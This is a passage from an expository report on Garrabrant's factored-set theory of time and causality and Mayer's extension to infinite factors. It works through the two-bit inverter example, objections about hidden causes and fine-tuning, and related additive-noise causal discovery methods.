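His example against it is an infinite sequence of coin tosses, with a factor for each toss. The questions "Did every coin land heads?" and "Did every coin land tails?" both depend on all the coins, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But if the tosses are independent, at least one of these outcomes has probability zero, whatever the biases of the coins. The answers are then independent in every allowed distribution, which contradicts the theorem.

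Mayer nevertheless extends the theorem to any family of independent variables, finite or infinite, in work that began as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn. The April 2025 version does this by fixing a reference distribution and treating events with probability zero under it as impossible. The theorem then covers every distribution that keeps the variables independent and also gives those events probability zero. The definition of a history also excludes those events. In the coin example, at least one of the two questions has a certain answer under the reference distribution, so its history is empty and the contradiction disappears.

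Conditioning also needs more care, because a continuous variable usually takes any particular value with probability zero, so one can't simply define a history separately for each value. Mayer lets the set of factors in the history vary with the value of the conditioning variable, and defines the history only up to events of probability zero.

The polynomial proof no longer works in this setting. Part of Mayer's replacement is a short argument about changing one factor at a time. Let P and Q be two distributions that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor. Their average also makes the factors independent. If events a and d are independent in P, in Q and in the average, a little algebra gives

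(P(a) − Q(a)) · (P(d) − Q(d)) = 0

So changing that factor can alter the probability of a or d, but not both. Mayer proves the same equation for conditional probabilities and uses it to show that no factor can matter to both variables.

The reference distribution is needed even with only two factors. Mayer constructs a conditioning variable whose values, with some exceptions, each leave four possible points, arranged as the corners of a rectangle. By the finite definition, the two coordinates should be orthogonal, since any hybrid of two corners is another corner. If the four corners are equally likely, the coordinates are independent. But when the points come from a uniform distribution over the whole space, one corner is slightly less likely than the other three (15/63 against 16/63 each, in one version), and the coordinates are dependent, so no single definition of history can be right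 for both distributions.

Garrabrant's conjecture covers the case of two factors with infinitely many values. Mayer's example is a counterexample to it if we keep the finite definition of history and use the standard definition of conditional independence for continuous variables. With a reference distribution, the theorem holds even for infinitely many factors, which is more than Garrabrant expected.

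Garrabrant had considered three ways to define orthogonality for infinitely many factors. One was to define the history as the intersection of all sufficient sets of factors. Under this definition, the question "Did only finitely many coins land heads?" is orthogonal to itself, which is odd. You can answer the question while ignoring any finite number of coins, so no individual coin is in its history. Garrabrant wondered whether this result was a good thing, because a classical theorem by Kolmogorov shows that such an event always has probability 0 or 1 when the tosses are independent. He still preferred another option, because he expected the intersection definition to break some of the basic rules of orthogonality that hold in the finite case. Mayer's definition is close to the intersection definition but ignores events of probability zero, and with that change all of those rules hold.

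## Inferring a direction from two bits

The guide's main example is an experiment that produces two bits, X and Y, with the probabilities below. As before, Z is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Probability | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y are dependent. X is 0 in 10% of all runs, but in only 1 of every 82 runs where Y is 0 and in half of the runs where Y is 1. Pearl's method can't find a direction from these two variables alone.

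Wache then looks at Z. When X is 0, Z is 0 with probability 1/10. When X is 1, the probability is 9/90, which is also 10%. So X and Z are independent. (An early version of the guide gave P(Z = 0) as 1/9 in one place, until a reader corrected it.)

An inverter is a component that should output the opposite of its input, and an unreliable one would behave like this. Let X be the input, which is 1 in 90% of runs, and Y the output. Z is 0 when the inverter fails, which happens in 10% of runs whatever the input. Wache concludes from the table alone that X comes before Y and causes it.

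### Which factored sets fit the table

Garrabrant defines a model as a factored set and a map from its elements to the observed outcomes. The model fits the data if two variables are orthogonal in the factored set exactly when they are independent in the data, with or without conditioning.

The simplest map leaves each outcome as it is, which gives four factorizations to try:

- With the single factor T, no two of X, Y and Z are orthogonal, but X and Z are independent in the data.
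- With X and Y as factors, X and Y are orthogonal, but they are dependent in the data.
- With Y and Z as factors, Y and Z are orthogonal, but they are dependent too. Z is 0 in 1 of every 82 runs where Y is 0 and in half of those where Y is 1.
- With X and Z as factors, X and Z are orthogonal and the other two pairs are not, which matches the data.

This fit holds whatever other variables we consider. Two variables that both vary can be independent here only if every combination of their values occurs, which takes at least four outcomes. Only pairs among X, Y and Z meet this condition, and conditioning on anything informative leaves fewer than four outcomes.

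The map matters when there is hidden structure, because it can send several elements to the same outcome. Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit that is a noisy copy of Y. One factor in that model has three values: set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or copy Y. Together with X and Z, this factor gives 12 elements, but there are eight possible three-bit strings. If Y is 0, for instance, "set it to 0" and "copy Y" produce the same string.

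In their 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues use the word "model" more loosely. A factored space model only has to reproduce the probabilities, so T alone is a model of any table. They call a model a "perfect map" if it also matches the independences among the chosen variables.

### Why X is before Y in every model

There are infinitely many models of the table, because you can always add factors that have no effect on the outcome. Finding one model in which X is before Y therefore doesn't settle the matter. Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y in all of them:

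1. You can compute X from Y and Z, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z).
2. X and Z are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(Z). All of h(X) is therefore in h(Y).
3. You can also compute Z from X and Y, so by the same argument all of h(Z) is in h(Y).
4. Z is not constant, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

(The published proof has an intersection sign in step 1 where it needs a union.)

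The argument also shows that Z is strictly before Y, because swapping X and Z leaves the table unchanged. This makes sense for the inverter, where the input and the failure together determine the output.

With three bits, Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before the third bit. Pearl's method would not determine the direction of that chain from those three bits alone.

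Garrabrant suggests that the two-bit result is also about concepts, since X and Z are more basic than Y, which is derived from them. In Goodman's example, number and colour would come before grueness. But if zeros and ones are equally common, grueness is independent of colour, just as number is, and the probabilities no longer give a reason to treat number as more basic than grueness.

Two fair coins are an extreme case. No factored set can match them, because the proof above would put X strictly before Y and, since Y and Z are also independent, Y strictly before X. The same contradiction arises for the inverter if its input is 0 half the time, however often it fails.

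### Could Y have come first?

One reader of the guide replied with a short program that produces exactly the guide's table, even though it chooses Y before X. The program sets Y to 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it chooses X with a fair coin. If Y is 0, it sets X to 0 with probability 1/82.

Wache agreed but replied that the program works only because its numbers are finely tuned. If we raise the 1/82 to 2/82, Z is 0 about 18% of the time when X is 0 and 10% of the time when X is 1, so X and Z are no longer independent. If Y came first, we would almost never see X and Z be independent.

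This is correct, but a program that chooses X first also needs tuning. Suppose it sets Y to 0 with probability a when X is 0 and with probability b when X is 1. Then Z is 0 with probability a when X is 0 and 1 − b when X is 1, so X and Z are independent only if a + b = 1. In the guide's table, a is 10% and b is 90%. If we raise a to 20% and leave b unchanged, X and Z are no longer independent. Each program has three probabilities to choose, and they must happen to satisfy one equation.

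No coincidence is needed if the process generates X and Z separately and then calculates Y. The comparison is therefore between a process that flips a bit at a fixed rate and all other processes, including most of those in which X causes Y.

Another reader doubted that faithfulness is reasonable for a variable like Z, which Wache constructed from the other two. Theorems show that faithfulness almost always holds in some settings, such as linear models with randomly chosen coefficients, but they don't cover this case. The reader also gave an example where it fails. If Y and Z are both exact copies of X, then X and Y are independent given Z, which the graph Y ← X → Z doesn't imply. Wache replied that three copies are really one variable, so the graph should have only one node, but conceded that the theorem's conditions don't hold for the two bits. The reader remained unconvinced and later asked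 for precise assumptions that would rule out Y causing X.

I think the best defence is Bayesian, and a commenter suggested something close to it. Suppose you give some prior probability to a process that flips X at a fixed rate, and spread the rest smoothly over other processes. If X and Z keep looking independent as the data accumulate, you should become increasingly confident that the rate is fixed. The right prior depends on the subject, since a fixed rate is a natural guess for a noisy wire but less so for most pairs of yes-or-no facts.

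The rain example from the start of this report happens to pass the test. Rain and wet pavement agree on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry ones, so we would infer from Garrabrant's theory that rain comes first. But if the pavement were wet on 5% of dry days instead of 10%, they would agree on 95% of dry days. The single factor T would then fit the data, and we couldn't infer any order.

We could check for a coincidence by changing the conditions. If we change how often the inverter's input is 1, the inverter still fails 10% of the time for either input. But if we change the first reader's program so that Y is 1 in 30% of runs, Z is 0 about 5% of the time when X is 0 and 18% of the time when X is 1. This check needs data from several settings, and the guide's example has only one table.

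### Could a hidden cause explain both bits?

Wache also argues the case with Pearl's graphs to reassure sceptics, adding Z as a third node. Four graphs give the right independences. In the simplest, X and Z both have arrows to Y. In two others, a hidden common cause replaces one of those arrows, and in the fourth, a separate hidden common cause replaces each arrow. None of the four has an arrow from Y to X, but X causes Y in only two of them.

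Wache first tried to rule out the hidden causes by arguing that X and Y together determine W, because they determine the whole outcome. A reader objected that this isn't true of hidden causes in general. A fire could cause both smoke from a kitchen window and screams from the house, but smoke and screams don't guarantee a fire. Another reader pointed out that X and Z play the same role in the table, so if a hidden cause is possible for one, it must be possible for the other.

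Wache accepted the correction and revised the argument. Suppose W is a hidden common cause of Y and Z. X and Y always determine Z, but in this graph they give no further information about Z once you know W. W must therefore determine Z by itself. Wache concludes that the graph reduces to the simplest one, and that the same reasoning works for a hidden cause of X and Y.

I don't think this is enough to show that X causes Y. Suppose the wire that feeds the inverter also lights a lamp, and X records whether the lamp is on. The lamp always matches the wire, so the table is the same, but unscrewing the lamp wouldn't change the inverter's output. In *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, Lee and Spekkens (2015) prove that for every model with an arrow between two bits, there is one with only hidden common causes that produces the same distributions. A table for two bits therefore can't show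 that one causes the other. Their worked example uses XOR.

Garrabrant's theory treats the lamp and the wire as the same variable because they carry the same information. X is before Y in both cases. This doesn't imply that changing X would change Y, which is what "X causes Y" normally means in Pearl's theory.

If we allow coincidences, the hidden cause doesn't even have to determine X. One of the common-cause models in Lee and Spekkens' catalogue can produce the guide's table exactly. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault in 20% of runs. Without the fault, X is always 1 and Y is always 0. With the fault, X is 0 in half of runs and Y is independently 1 in 90% of them. X and Z are independent only because the fault rate is 20%. If it were 30%, Z would be 0 in 10% of the runs where X is 0 and about 16% of those where X is 1. These values are finely tuned, but they are round numbers that an engineer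 might well choose.

### Earlier methods based on independent noise

Researchers could already infer this kind of direction without factored sets. In an additive noise model, the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause: Y = f(X) + N. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf extended this idea from continuous to discrete variables in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009). For cyclic variables, such as months, the addition wraps around, and when there are only two values it is the same as XOR.

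Their rule is to fit a model in each direction and check whether the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause. If the noise is independent in only one direction, they infer that direction, because they consider it the simpler explanation. If it is independent in both, they answer "I do not know". They would give that answer for an inverter with a fair input, for which Garrabrant's definition gives no model.

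For two bits, the check is a single equation, which Lee and Spekkens rederive with algebraic methods that also cover other kinds of noise. Y is X XOR independent noise only if

P(00) · P(10) = P(01) · P(11)

In the guide's table, both sides are 0.0081. For the opposite direction, P(00) · P(01) would have to equal P(10) · P(11), but the products are 0.0009 and 0.0729. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this work as an existing method that uses independence between functions of variables, but note that it only handles two binary variables.

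XOR noise can also be used with more than two variables. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014) uses it to recover causal structure from binary datasets and reports promising results on artificial and real data. *Causal Order Identification to Address Confounding* (2021) describes a version for bits that chooses the direction in which independence is more likely, assuming there are no hidden common causes.

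The main weakness of all these methods is the assumption about noise. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls it "a very substantive assumption" and says it is less natural for discrete data. The guide's inference depends on the same assumption, expressed as the claim that X and Z are separate factors. Garrabrant adds a more general theory, which covers any variable definable on the outcomes and can combine several independences, as in the three-bit example.

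### From XOR to other operations

In the 2025 version of his paper, Mayer generalizes the two-bit argument by replacing XOR with any group operation, which is a way of combining two values that can always be undone, such as addition. If A is structurally independent of A combined with C, then A is before C. The proof is the first half of Garrabrant's. You can recover A from C and the combination, and A shares no factors with the combination, so all of A's history must be in C's.

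For example, suppose a household's total spending is independent of its rent. If that independence comes from the structure, rent is before the rest of the spending. Perhaps the household sets a budget without considering the rent, pays the rent, and spends what is left.

To infer structure from probabilities, Mayer assumes that the distribution is in "general position", meaning that the observed independence would also hold for other probabilities of the background variables. To conclude that A is an ancestor of C in a causal graph, he must also assume that each variable in the graph has some noise of its own.

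General position excludes some very common distributions, including any joint normal distribution of two variables that are correlated, but not perfectly. Subtracting the right multiple of the first variable from the second leaves a remainder that is independent of the first, and the same works with the roles reversed. By Mayer's lemma, each variable would then be before the other, so they would have the same history. The remainder is computed from the two variables, so its history would lie within that shared history. But it shares no factors with the first variable, so its history would be empty and it would have to be constant, even though it actually varies. Peters and colleagues mention the same exception for linear additive noise models, which can fit in both directions when the variables are normal.

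### What a practical method would need

Nobody has yet turned the theory into a general method for analysing data. When a reader asked how to find the right factorization, Wache answered that one first suspects a direction and then proves it using histories, and that she didn't know of a written procedure.

Garrabrant considers two ways to automate this. A computer could search for models that fit the data but lack the suspected order, which can only show that the order doesn't follow, or for proofs like the one above, which can only show that it does. He doesn't know whether either search can be made efficient, or even whether the problem is decidable, meaning that some program would always reach an answer. It would be decidable if the number of outcomes could be used to calculate a limit on how large a model needs to be, because a program could then check every model up to that size. The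 2024 and 2025 papers don't give such a limit.

The amount of data to check is also a problem. Three bits have 4,140 partitions, so there are about 71 billion statements of the form "A and D are independent given C", although many are trivial or repeated.

Garrabrant suggests that one might skip the independences and work directly with the probabilities. A model with two binary factors has two free probabilities, while a table with four outcomes has three, so the model can produce only those tables that lie on a surface in the space of all possible tables. Lee and Spekkens find surfaces of this kind for two bits, but they expect the calculations to become impractical for larger problems.

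Finally, real data are samples, in which independence is never exact. In 1,000 runs of the guide's experiment, X would be 0 about 100 times, and the measured failure rate in those runs would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A small dependence between X and Z could easily go unnoticed, so Wache's argument that exact independence almost never happens by chance doesn't apply directly.

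Peters and colleagues give an example of a test on samples. They simulated 3,000 models with cyclic variables and drew 2,000 data points from each. Their method found the right direction about 95% of the time and never chose the wrong one. From data on 1,000 abalone, a kind of sea snail, it also correctly inferred that sex affects length, diameter and height. But as they added more of the 4,177 animals in the dataset, the independence test eventually rejected even the correct direction, because the noise was only approximately independent. A method based on factored sets would face the same difficulty. Mayer's 2025 paper still lists causal discovery as further work and includes no tests on data.
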